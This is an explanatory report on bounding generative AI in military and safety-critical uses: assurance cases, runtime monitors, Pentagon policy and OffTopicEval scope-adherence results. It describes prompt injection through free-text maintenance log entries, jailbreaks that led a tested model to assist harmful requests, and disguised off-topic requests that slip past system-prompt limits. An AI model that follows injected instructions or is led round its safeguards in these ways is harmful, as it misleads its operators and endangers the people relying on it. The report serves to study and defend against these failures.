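# Bounding generative AI in military and safety-critical use

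## What it means to bound a generative AI system

A generative AI system is software that produces new text, images, program code or plans in response to a request. The most widely used kind is the large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text. It takes requests in ordinary language, accepts almost any request and can return almost any text. That breadth is much of its commercial appeal, but it is a problem in work where an error can injure or kill. Organisations that want to use a generative AI system in such work try to bound it. They set limits on what it may receive, produce, do or be used for, and enforce those limits through means such as a program, a supervisor or a legal agreement.

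Bounding a generative AI system is rarely a small job. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026) expects higher-risk uses to require work more like building custom software than using a bought program, because the buyer has to build a wider system around the model to compensate for its failures. He finds almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software has come to depend on when a model would directly control medical treatment or a car's movements.

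### How a model produces its output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

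Suppose the text so far reads "The left hydraulic pump was" and only three tokens are likely enough to matter: "replaced" with a score of 2, "inspected" with 1 and "removed" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so about a third of runs will produce "inspected" or "removed". At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "replaced" rises to 87%. A lower temperature makes replies more repeatable, but if the technicians had only inspected the pump, it would also make the false word more frequent. A log entry that the operator includes in the prompt does affect the scores, but nothing in the procedure checks the chosen word against that entry.

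A plausible but false output of this kind is called a hallucination. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer to call it a failure, because "hallucination" suggests that the model has some awareness of truth and falsehood. One of their examples is Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which can add phrases that nobody spoke. In medical records, this can result in a wrong list of prescribed drugs.

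### Why the usual method does not work

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the established way of engineering things that must not fail. Engineers first look for hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. They write requirements that remove or reduce those hazards, and derive a specification for each component from the requirements. Then they verify that the specification meets the requirements, that the finished component meets the specification, and that anything in the component that nobody asked for, typically an unused function in a software library, does no harm.

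A language model fits this scheme badly at almost every step. Its developer never wrote a specification of its behaviour. Khlaaf (2023) writes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of such a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Its input space is open, so nobody can list the cases it must handle. Nearly all of its capabilities are ones that nobody asked for. A buyer who wants summaries, for example, also acquires whatever ability the model has to write malware or give medical advice.

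Bloomfield and Rushby show why testing alone is not enough when the stakes are high. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is about even. Civil aviation wants catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours. Testing alone would therefore take around 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years, and a thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century. Aircraft software does not depend on testing alone, because engineers examine its design beforehand. If they have good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of another 10n. Engineers lack this prior confidence in a neural network because nobody can yet read its inner workings in the required detail.

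Not every use needs a failure rate as low as aviation's, and testing may be able to show that a system meets a target of one failure in a thousand. But the tests have to be a random sample of real use, and Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the usual benchmarks for AI systems are not.

Generality causes a further difficulty, the one that bounds address most directly. An engineer can foresee the hazards of a system with a known function in a known place, but a list of hazards for a general-purpose model would have to cover every function and place. Khlaaf points to aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. On this view, somebody must define the task a model will be used for and keep the system to it, but need not first show that the model is safe for all conceivable tasks.

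### Input, output and scenario bounds

At a hypothetical air force depot, technicians type a log entry after every job. An assistant built on a language model condenses the last thirty days of entries for one aircraft into a page, which an engineer reads when planning the next inspections.

An input bound limits the requests, documents or data that reach the model. In this example, the engineer picks an aircraft and a range of dates from a menu, and the assistant receives only the matching entries. Without a free-text box, the engineer has little room to make out-of-scope requests, meaning requests outside the assigned task, whether harmful (how to disable an alarm) or harmless (a recipe). The entries themselves are free text, however, so prompt injection is still possible. A technician or an intruder could type an instruction into an entry, and the model might follow it as though it came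 from the engineer.

An output bound limits what the model may produce, or which of its outputs may take effect. The depot might require that each sentence of the summary carry the number of the log entry behind it, that no summary pronounce an aircraft fit to fly, and that every summary remain a draft until the engineer accepts it. Output bounds matter more once the system can act. An agent is a model connected to tools and memory that carries out a task over many steps, and if the depot turned its assistant into an agent that orders spare parts, the bound would have to settle which orders go through without a signature. (For a military command agent, even saying what the mission includes is difficult.)

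A scenario bound limits the tasks, users, places and conditions of use. The depot could confine the assistant to licensed engineers planning routine inspections on two types of transport aircraft, and prohibit its use for accident investigations or for fault-finding on an aircraft about to depart. This kind of bound is the hardest to enforce from inside the software, because a breach may leave no trace in the text. An engineer can make the same menu choice and get the same page for a permitted purpose or a prohibited one. Bloomfield and Rushby give a parallel from education, where a checker attached to an essay-rewriting model cannot tell a non-native speaker polishing a draft from a plagiarist.

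### What holds a bound in place

Writing a bound down does nothing by itself. Five means of enforcement recur in practice, and they fail in quite different ways.

A developer can train the model to decline certain requests. This costs the buyer nothing and applies wherever the model is deployed, but the model produces refusals by the same sampling process as all its other output, so a trained refusal is at best a strong tendency. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from the US AI Safety Institute's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The model could assist with potentially harmful requests when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around refusals. Newer models may well resist jailbreaks better. Bloomfield and Rushby add that further training for a special purpose can unintentionally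 weaken such protections.

Software outside the model can check or block its inputs and outputs. Such software is a guardrail, although Bloomfield and Rushby call it a guard and keep "guardrail" for protections inside the model. They separate the two because an internal protection depends on the model's own interpretation of the situation, so an error in that interpretation makes both the model and the protection fail. An external guardrail is strong when the property it checks is simple. A conventional navigation system can tell whether a drone has left its permitted airspace and steer it back, whatever the AI on board was attempting. At the depot, an ordinary program can confirm that every entry number in a summary exists. Checking that a sentence reports its entry faithfully requires a grasp of language, and so usually a second model that makes errors of its own. Software can also remove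 forbidden tokens before each token is sampled, a technique called constrained decoding.

Restricted access, by contrast, does not depend on what the model writes. If the assistant's database account can read but not write, none of its outputs can alter the log. The restriction can still fail if an administrator widens a permission for convenience or overlooks a route onto the network. A person can also always transfer an output by hand, as when an engineer copies a wrong part number into the ordering system.

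Of the ways to bound an AI system, organisations turn most readily to human procedure and describe it least well. Khlaaf adopts a typology from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price with nine roles for a "human in the loop", including catching errors, bearing accountability, slowing things down and merely being present as a "warm body". If a rule only requires an engineer to approve each summary, it is unclear which role the engineer is meant to fill, and by the fortieth summary of a shift the engineer may well be just a warm body. Habli and colleagues note that staff who do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system cannot oversee it. They also describe a study of drug infusions in intensive care, where the standard procedure required nurses to have a written prescription first. Nurses sometimes went ahead without one in emergencies or when doctors were too busy to write it. These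 departures were often sensible, but they mean that a written procedure is weak evidence of what people do.

A contract, finally, binds the parties but does not change the software. The supplier's terms may forbid certain uses, or the customer may insist on notice before the model changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stresses the value of such notice, since suppliers can update proprietary models without telling the people whose systems depend on them. A contract fails when one side cannot see what the other is doing, when the parties can dispute whether the wording permits a use, or when the stronger party demands new terms.

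Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining several means of bounding a system, but they warn against simply multiplying their failure rates. Two protections that each fail once in 10⁴ demands have a combined failure rate of one in 10⁸ only if their failures are independent, and no feasible amount of testing can establish that independence. The same entry in garbled shorthand could mislead the model, the second model that checks it and a tired engineer.

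### The operational design domain

Automated driving has the most developed method for writing a scenario bound. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the written set of conditions under which engineers have designed a system to work safely. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from SAE J3016, an industry standard for driving automation, and sorts the conditions into stationary elements such as road type and signs, transient ones such as weather and lighting, and moving ones such as pedestrians. A vehicle should engage its automation only inside the declared domain. If it reaches an unmarked road where nobody can be sure it will perform safely, the automation should stay off or promptly switch to a fallback, such as a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a low-risk state.

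Khlaaf proposes writing such a document for each application of a general-purpose model, with new categories in place of roads and weather. A short version for the depot's assistant could look like this.

| Khlaaf's category | Entry for the maintenance-log assistant |
|---|---|
| Application | Defence; summaries of log entries for planning routine inspections of two transport aircraft types |
| Users and agents | Licensed engineers, who check each summary against the numbered entries; technicians, who write the entries; the depot's software office, which owns the system |
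| Vector (where a fault or attack can enter) | Free text in the log; the database connection; the screen layout; model updates from the supplier |
| Protected characteristics | Language: the summary may drop or distort entries by technicians who write in a second language |
| Assets | Aircraft, maintenance records, engineers' time |

Assessors then go through combinations of these entries and ask what could go wrong. One hazard on the resulting list might be that two shifts describe the same hydraulic leak in different words, the summary treats it as two trivial remarks, and the engineer postpones an inspection. Khlaaf grades each hazard by severity, from minor to catastrophic, and by frequency, from improbable to frequent. The leak could bring down an aircraft, so the hazard's severity is catastrophic, but its frequency is unknown. Khlaaf acknowledges this problem and leaves estimating likelihoods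 as an open problem outside the proposal. This is a serious gap, because the ranking of hazards depends on both severity and frequency.

In driving, a sensor can at least try to detect rain or missing lane markings, but it cannot do this for most entries in the table. Those entries help people think of hazards, but the running system cannot use them to decide when to stop. The depot would have to add conditions for a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system is still within its bounds. The monitor could test whether the aircraft type is on the approved list, whether the database has synchronised that day, and whether the supplier has changed the model version. If any test fails, the assistant shows no summary and the engineer falls back to reading the raw log. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the monitor itself then needs assurance.

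### Assurance cases, and two meanings of "cannot"

The usual way to persuade someone that these measures are enough is an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence. When the claims concern safety, it is called a safety case. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to Habli and colleagues, and other British industries followed after disasters of their own. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 calls for an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment, so it is hard to make a safety case for a general-purpose model with no stated context.

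The form has three parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the assistant is acceptably safe for planning routine inspections at this depot". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results or a record of account permissions. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually through smaller claims. For example, the depot might argue that the assistant cannot alter the log, and that the engineer sees every entry marked urgent because ordinary software displays those entries beside the summary.

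The method has critics. Habli and colleagues, who advocate it, acknowledge that it lacks robust evidence of effectiveness as a way of regulating and that it can become a paperwork exercise. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted that danger.

The most useful statements about bounded AI systems are what Lee and colleagues call capability-limited claims, under which a system is safe because it lacks some ability. One of their examples is "System X cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment", where actuation commands are signals that make machinery move. They divide these claims into control-based claims, which rest on design choices outside the model, such as a missing network connection, and intrinsic claims, which rest on the model's learned behaviour. Their example of an intrinsic claim is that the system "cannot initiate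 tasks or alter parameters without explicit human instruction".

Both examples use the word "cannot", but if the limit lies in training, it is usually more accurate to say that the system will not do the thing, so far as anyone has observed. An inspector can check a "cannot" claim by examining permissions, wiring and code, and the result covers inputs that nobody thought of. A "will not" claim rests mainly on watching behaviour. Showing with 95% confidence that a model breaks a rule less than once in a thousand requests takes about 3,000 consecutive requests without a breach, drawn at random from real use. Even that is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an adversary, who does not choose requests at random.

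A claim that a system "cannot" do something holds for only one configuration, and it usually covers the system's actions but not the content of its output. The depot's assistant, for example, cannot move a control surface or sign off a repair, but it can still tell an engineer that a pump was replaced when it was not.

### Emergent risk

The discussion so far covers only hazards that somebody has thought of. An emergent risk is a hazard that nobody specified in advance and that appears only when a model is retrained, combined with other components or put to use.

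Retraining changes the model on which the evidence was gathered. If the supplier ships a new version that writes smoother summaries but leaves out more minor entries, last year's test results describe only the old version. Lee and colleagues list fine-tuning, refreshed data, combination with other models and wider access to tools among the changes that invalidate earlier evidence.

Parts that each work as their designers intended can still cause an accident when combined. Bloomfield and Rushby classify Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France 447 as system failures of this kind, or as mixtures of such failures and component faults. At the depot, a search tool could return the ten most relevant entries and a model could summarise them faithfully, leaving the reader unaware of the eleventh.

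Using the system changes people's behaviour as well as the workload. Engineers who come to trust the summaries may stop opening the log, and technicians who learn what the summaries pick up may start writing their entries to suit the system. Testing the model will not reveal these changes, but safety engineers have methods for examining more than the model. In one of them, HAZOP, they consider what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding "is a lie" and "is biased" to that list. They also report that a broader method, which covers the surrounding organisation, revealed previously unrecognised hazards in a prescription-monitoring system and in a face recognition system for criminal justice.

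This kind of analysis will still miss things, and how much remains to be found depends on how the faults are distributed. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the engineer Philip Koopman. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. Both systems will fail seriously about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, the first system's operators will have seen nearly all of its faults, while the second's will have seen about 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect better models to have fewer minor failures but see little reason to think serious ones will decline significantly. If they are right, much of the search for emergent risk has to happen while the system is in service. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that at most a tenth linked their claims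 to monitoring in operation.

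## How the Pentagon decides which uses are allowed

The US Department of Defense has approached generative AI in two ways. In 2023 and 2024 it encouraged each project team to show that a language model suited a particular job before deploying one, which is a scenario bound. Since December 2025 it has offered general-purpose chatbots to most of its workforce and has mainly limited the data that people may put into them, which is an input bound. A limit on data does little to control what people do with the answers, so it is a poor substitute for a limit on uses. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, although only Congress can change its legal name.)

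### Task Force Lima

The Defense Department issued interim guidance on generative AI in 2023. That August, the Deputy Secretary of Defense created Task Force Lima to evaluate the technology and recommend how the military should use it. The task force was part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for AI across the department. Defense One's *The Pentagon's generative-AI task force* (2024) reported that it was planned to last 18 months. Within six months it had collected more than 180 use cases, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024). Its head, Navy Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo, wanted to find out where people wished to use the tools. This is a sensible way to discover possible uses, but it does not determine which ones should be allowed.

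CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* says leaders should "only deploy GenAI in situations for which it is well suited", and users should understand its capabilities and limitations before deploying it in applications critical to safety or security. It cites hallucinations, security vulnerabilities, the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs and the limited techniques for testing them.

This is only a first step toward bounding the scenarios, because the summary gives no test for "well suited." The condition on critical applications is also weaker than it looks, because a user's understanding that a model invents facts doesn't stop the model from inventing them.

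The task force wanted units to keep running pilots, with test and evaluation teams embedded in them, to find risks that nobody had specified. It reported that units were already discovering technical and policy problems this way. A pilot can show how people really use a tool if somebody records what goes wrong. CDAO then recommended closing the task force and spreading its work among permanent offices, and the task force ended in December 2024.

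### The Generative AI Toolkit

That month CDAO published a toolkit to put an earlier memorandum, *Guidelines & Guardrails for Governance of Generative AI*, into practice. "Guardrails" here means rules for organisations, not software that filters a model's inputs and outputs. The toolkit has the same structure as a general Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023, but CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) lists 33 additional tools, along with new or modified questions. One addition is a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI is the right technology for its needs.

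The toolkit divides a project into seven stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use. At each stage, the team answers questions and can pick tools to help answer them. Some questions are labeled GATE, which means the team should settle them before going further.

The most important question for bounding a system is what the limits of its intended use are. A good answer would resemble an operational design domain, naming the task, the users, the data and the conditions under which people must stop relying on the system. An answer such as "supporting staff productivity" would exclude almost nothing, leaving every later test without a defined target.

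The team also assesses whether the proposal is suitable, feasible and advisable. In the ordinary sense of these words, a use is suitable if generative AI is a good kind of tool for the task, feasible if the team has the data, computing power and skills to make it work, and advisable if the benefit justifies the risk. A project can easily meet two of these criteria and fail the third. For example, a chatbot that recommends drug doses to a field medic might be feasible to build but still a bad idea.

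Most of this is optional. CDAO describes the toolkit as a technical resource for a "federated" approach, in which each military service or agency governs its own projects. In *Responsible AI Toolkit*, its guide to the parent version, CDAO urges even small teams to work through every step but lets them tailor the material and start at any point in a project. A team could therefore open the toolkit for the first time when its product is ready to deploy. As a technical resource, the toolkit gives nobody the power to stop a project, so its gates are binding only where a service or agency makes passing them a condition of approval.

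### Two proposals put through the assessment

An after-action report is a unit's account of what it planned for an exercise or operation, what happened and what it should do differently. Suppose a brigade's training staff want a language model to summarise forty such reports from the past year's exercises.

Summarizing the lessons in exercise reports is a suitable task because both the reports and the summary are prose, and small differences in wording between runs do little harm. Conventional software would struggle, since a keyword search misses the connection when two units describe the same radio failure in different words. The task is also feasible, because the reports already exist and the staff who ran the exercises can judge a summary. They could test the model on ten past exercises whose lessons they have already agreed on and count how many lessons it leaves out or makes up.

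Whether the use is advisable depends on how people use the summary. If the staff use it to plan the next exercise, a missed lesson usually does little harm, and they can return to the reports. The same summary is much more dangerous if a commander uses it to decide whether a battalion is ready to deploy. The statement of intended use should therefore permit using the summary to plan training and prohibit using it to judge a unit's readiness or an officer's performance. Reports of near misses with live ammunition should reach the staff by a route that does not depend on the model.

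Suppose a surveillance team wants to sort drone images of a road into five classes: car, lorry, bus, ambulance and empty road. A generative model that accepts images could do this, but the proposal does badly on suitability because the team has a fixed list of answers, which suits a conventional image classifier. Such a classifier typically turns scores into probabilities with the same formula as a language model, but it has five classes to choose from instead of many thousands of tokens. The software takes the most probable class, so it can only return one of the five. A generative model might reply "a white van, possibly making deliveries", and might give a different label on a second run. A developer could use constrained decoding to force it to choose one of the five labels, but the team would then be running a very large model for a task that a small one could do.

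The classifier is also easier to test. The team sets aside images that it did not use in training and counts the errors for each class. If one image in a thousand shows an ambulance, a random sample of 10,000 images will contain about ten. That is far too few to measure how often the classifier mistakes an ambulance for a lorry, so the team has to collect images of ambulances deliberately.

The generative model can make sense when labelled images are scarce or the classes change every week, because a large pretrained model may need fewer examples. The classifier will put a tractor into one of the five classes unless the team adds a "none of these" class and sends doubtful images to a person. An output bound guarantees that the answer comes from the list, but the answer can still be wrong. Whether a use is advisable again depends on the next step, since a wrong label matters much less in counting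 traffic than in choosing a target.

### Which data may go in

The department's firmest limits concern data. Employees were typing queries into commercial chatbots, and Task Force Lima worried that this would cause spills, in which sensitive information ends up on a system not authorized to hold it. CDAO recommended expanding two secured experimental platforms, the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, to give employees an alternative.

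For cloud services, the department expresses the limit as an Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest authorisation for environments that hold sensitive but unclassified information, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A tool cleared to Level 5 may handle an unclassified maintenance log but not a secret operation order, which belongs on a separate network. Like other access restrictions, this limit does not depend on the model's behaviour, but it does require people to label documents correctly and not retype them on the wrong machine.

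A system also normally needs an authority to operate (ATO) before it runs on a military network. An ATO is a senior official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running the system in a stated environment. The official considers evidence about things like who can log in and how the provider separates data, encrypts it and fixes vulnerabilities. An interim authorisation allows a system to run for testing only.

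An authorization to operate (ATO) means that an official has accepted a system's security risk. It is not evidence that a model does any particular job well. The official could be right to accept the security risk of a chatbot that leaves one lesson in five out of a summary. The department added an OpenAI product to its list of tools for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). That testing helps assess whether an adversary can steal the data, but a commander who sees the tool on an approved list could easily think the approval covers more than security.

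The department wants authorisations to be accepted more widely. Task Force Lima recommended ATOs that every part of the department would accept. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* describes a memo of 27 October 2026 in which Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of common authorisations for commercial services on classified networks. Shared authorisations would spare suppliers repeated security reviews, but they would also remove a point at which a local official might ask what the tool is for.

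Data limits can fail when a system combines information, because several unclassified facts can add up to a classified one. Task Force Lima singled out this problem, known as classification by aggregation, for research. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness data and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units will have trouble in the next 60 days, and the answer is an assessment of military vulnerabilities that no single document contained. Broadcom sells security products, so Lee has an interest in the warning, but his reasoning is sound because checking each input cannot catch a secret that first appears in the output.

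Two developments make this weakness more important. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, the department's principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, said in October 2026 that leaders expect components to share and expose their data. That same month, the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage classification itself (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If an AI system wrongly marks a document as unclassified, the input bound on every other AI system will let the document through.

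### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a web platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The first product on it was Google's Gemini for Government, and the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. All three are at Impact Level 5. Claude was also on the original list, but a dispute over Anthropic's usage terms kept it off the platform.

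GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users at its launch to 1.5 million by mid-June (Constantin, 2026). Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July, and in September Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million in one week. These figures are not directly comparable, since Constantin counts daily users, Kelley counts users without specifying a period, and Graham counts users in a week, but they do show that GenAI.mil is no longer a pilot. CDAO (2026) calls it the department's official enterprise AI platform and in June moved GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching policy documents, onto it.

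If the brigade's training staff tested their summaries with Gemini and a colleague later runs the same prompt in Grok, the earlier tests provide very little evidence about the new summaries. Lee and colleagues' advice on safety cases is that a change of model invalidates earlier evidence. That applies as much when a user picks another model from a drop-down menu as when a supplier updates one.

ChatGPT Mil also lets users build custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with saved instructions and files for one repeated task, such as filling in travel forms. A custom GPT has a kind of scenario bound, because its author has chosen its purpose. But the author may be the only person who has considered that purpose, and the saved instructions steer the model without preventing it from doing other things.

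The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force builds more ambitious agents. Its lead, Captain Ryan Hetrick, told a conference in November 2026 that his team had built one in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. He said that it cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that his team then enlisted the cyber officers involved to help spread it. Building a tool alongside its users is a good way to learn the real task. But those users saw the tool work only under their own conditions, and other units may have different networks, habits and data.

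The plainest rule on the platform is the ceiling on data. The department offered staff free training at the launch, but CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which should teach them the department's AI guidelines, is short of staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In the same article, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that the whole force needs AI literacy because service members will decide when to use these systems. If he is right, the scenario bound on an ordinary chat depends mostly on the user's judgement.

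### Whether the 2024 guidance still binds

It is unclear whether the Guidelines and Guardrails memo is still formally in force. It probably never had much power to compel anyone, and policy changes in 2026 have weakened it further.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The exception for statutory requirements does not cover the 2024 memo, which is not a statute. In a speech that Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reproduces in part, Hegseth named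 test and evaluation, as well as authority to operate, among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks".

The department has not renounced its older principles, however. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, still describes Responsible AI as the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. But implementation has lagged. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the responsible staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. It still had no charter when GAO reported.

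GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets, a set of six principles from 2021, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all involved generative AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". She was speaking of the 2021 memo, but the 2024 document is also a memorandum offering guidance, and project teams probably don't treat it as more binding than the principles it supports.

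The department can write binding AI rules. In October 2026 it told contracting officials to apply the administration's "unbiased AI" principles to purchases of language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that compliance is mandatory and that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an apparent violation. A similar contract clause could require a supplier to document a model's intended uses. Congress could go further, because the board could not waive a duty set by statute. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill called for AI governance frameworks and teams to oversee models. For now, a project team should probably treat the 2024 toolkit as good advice.

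### Open access or approval for each use

The case for opening the platform to everyone is stronger than critics of the January strategy may think. People without an official chatbot may well use an unofficial one, which would be worse for secrecy. Lugo argued that people can become comfortable with the tools and learn about them only by using them. No central office could have thought of most of the uses that 2 million people will find. Delay also means losing the time that the tools could save. Michael said that the software could cut the work of drafting a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, according to Fortune (2026), and the department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. Hegseth makes the broadest argument, that moving too slowly endangers national security more than "imperfect alignment" does.

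The savings are officials' own estimates, and they measure speed, not accuracy. Five hours is a good result only if someone has checked the figures in the report, and some of the other 195 hours may have been spent checking them. Hegseth's comparison also treats all the department's uses alike. Delaying approval of a tool for travel forms adds almost no safety, but spending a few weeks testing a tool that ranks threats could make it much safer. Daniels's position that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI seems right for uses where an error can kill, because a wrong answer doesn't help a commander even if it arrives sooner.

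Approving every use in advance would be impractical. The department counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026, few enough for an office to keep on a list. But if one in a hundred of GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users thought of a new use each week, and each use took an hour to review, the reviews would take 20,000 hours a week, or 500 people working full time.

GenAI.mil could also undermine a careful approval made elsewhere. The maintenance-log assistant at the hypothetical air force depot accepts only entries for a chosen aircraft and displays urgent entries separately. But an engineer in a hurry could paste the same log into GenAI.mil and ask whether the aircraft is fit to fly. If the log is unclassified, the data rule permits this, and none of the depot's protections would apply.

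The department can still review uses that become tools. A custom GPT or agent that one person shares with a whole unit has a purpose, an owner and a set of data connections that an official can examine, which nobody could do for a million separate chats. One narrow example is the Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which answers questions about waivers and procedures from a curated set of approved documents. A sensible rule would leave drafting and summarising open to everyone and require approval before a tool serves other people, changes a record or informs a decision about safety or force. The last condition would be the hardest to enforce, as the depot example shows.

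Army Cyber Command already makes such decisions for its AI agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Staff consider whether an agent can do each task alone or a human should check it. For now a human remains in the loop for all the work, and the command intends to loosen that control as agents prove reliable. This process bases permission on observed performance on a particular task, so it is much closer to a real scenario bound than a list of approved products. Its weakness is that the command retrains agents whenever they need it, and would have to repeat its tests each time before relying on an earlier permission.

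## Testing whether a model keeps to its assigned subject

A custom GPT on GenAI.mil gets its purpose from its saved instructions, and most purpose-built assistants work the same way. The developer writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message, describing the job and telling the model to decline everything else. A system prompt is the easiest way to limit an assistant's scope, and *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well it works. It worked well in the best models, but in most of the others it failed once an irrelevant question looked like part of the job.

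### How the test works

Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a hotel-booking assistant and a human-resources helper. They call the assistants "agents", but each is only a model with a system prompt. The bank helper is allowed to explain how to activate a card or where to check a balance. Its prompt forbids payments, financial advice and unrelated subjects, and includes a fixed sentence for declining such requests.

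ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 valid requests for each assistant, and three people had to agree that each request fell within the assistant's job. For plain out-of-scope requests, the researchers took 3,351 short multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test with subjects from astronomy to accounting. A small model checked each question's relevance to only one randomly chosen assistant, but all 21 assistants received the question. A few questions labeled out of scope may therefore be in scope for some assistants.

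Another model then rewrote each of these questions for each assistant, so that it looked like a normal part of that assistant's job but kept the same answer. An automated check gave the rewritten questions an average score of 98.55% for preserving the original content. Including the Chinese and Hindi versions, the test has 3,150 valid requests, 10,053 plain out-of-scope requests and 211,113 disguised ones.

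The score combines acceptance and refusal. Let A be the percentage of valid requests that a model accepts, and R the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised out-of-scope requests. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

Qwen-3 235B, a large model from Alibaba, accepted 99.05% of valid requests in English (A). It refused 99.32% of the plain out-of-scope requests and 28.70% of the disguised ones, which average to an R of 64.01. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R, 77.77. A model that answers everything would get 50 with an ordinary average, but it gets zero with the harmonic mean, as does a model that refuses everything. The score is still generous in one respect, because a model that handles every valid and plain out-of-scope request correctly but answers every disguised one would get 67.

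### What the models did

Lei and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six closed ones, which they tested only in English. These are some of the English results, rounded.

| Model | Accepts valid requests | Refuses plain out-of-scope requests | Refuses disguised requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
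| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 25% | 2% | 24 |

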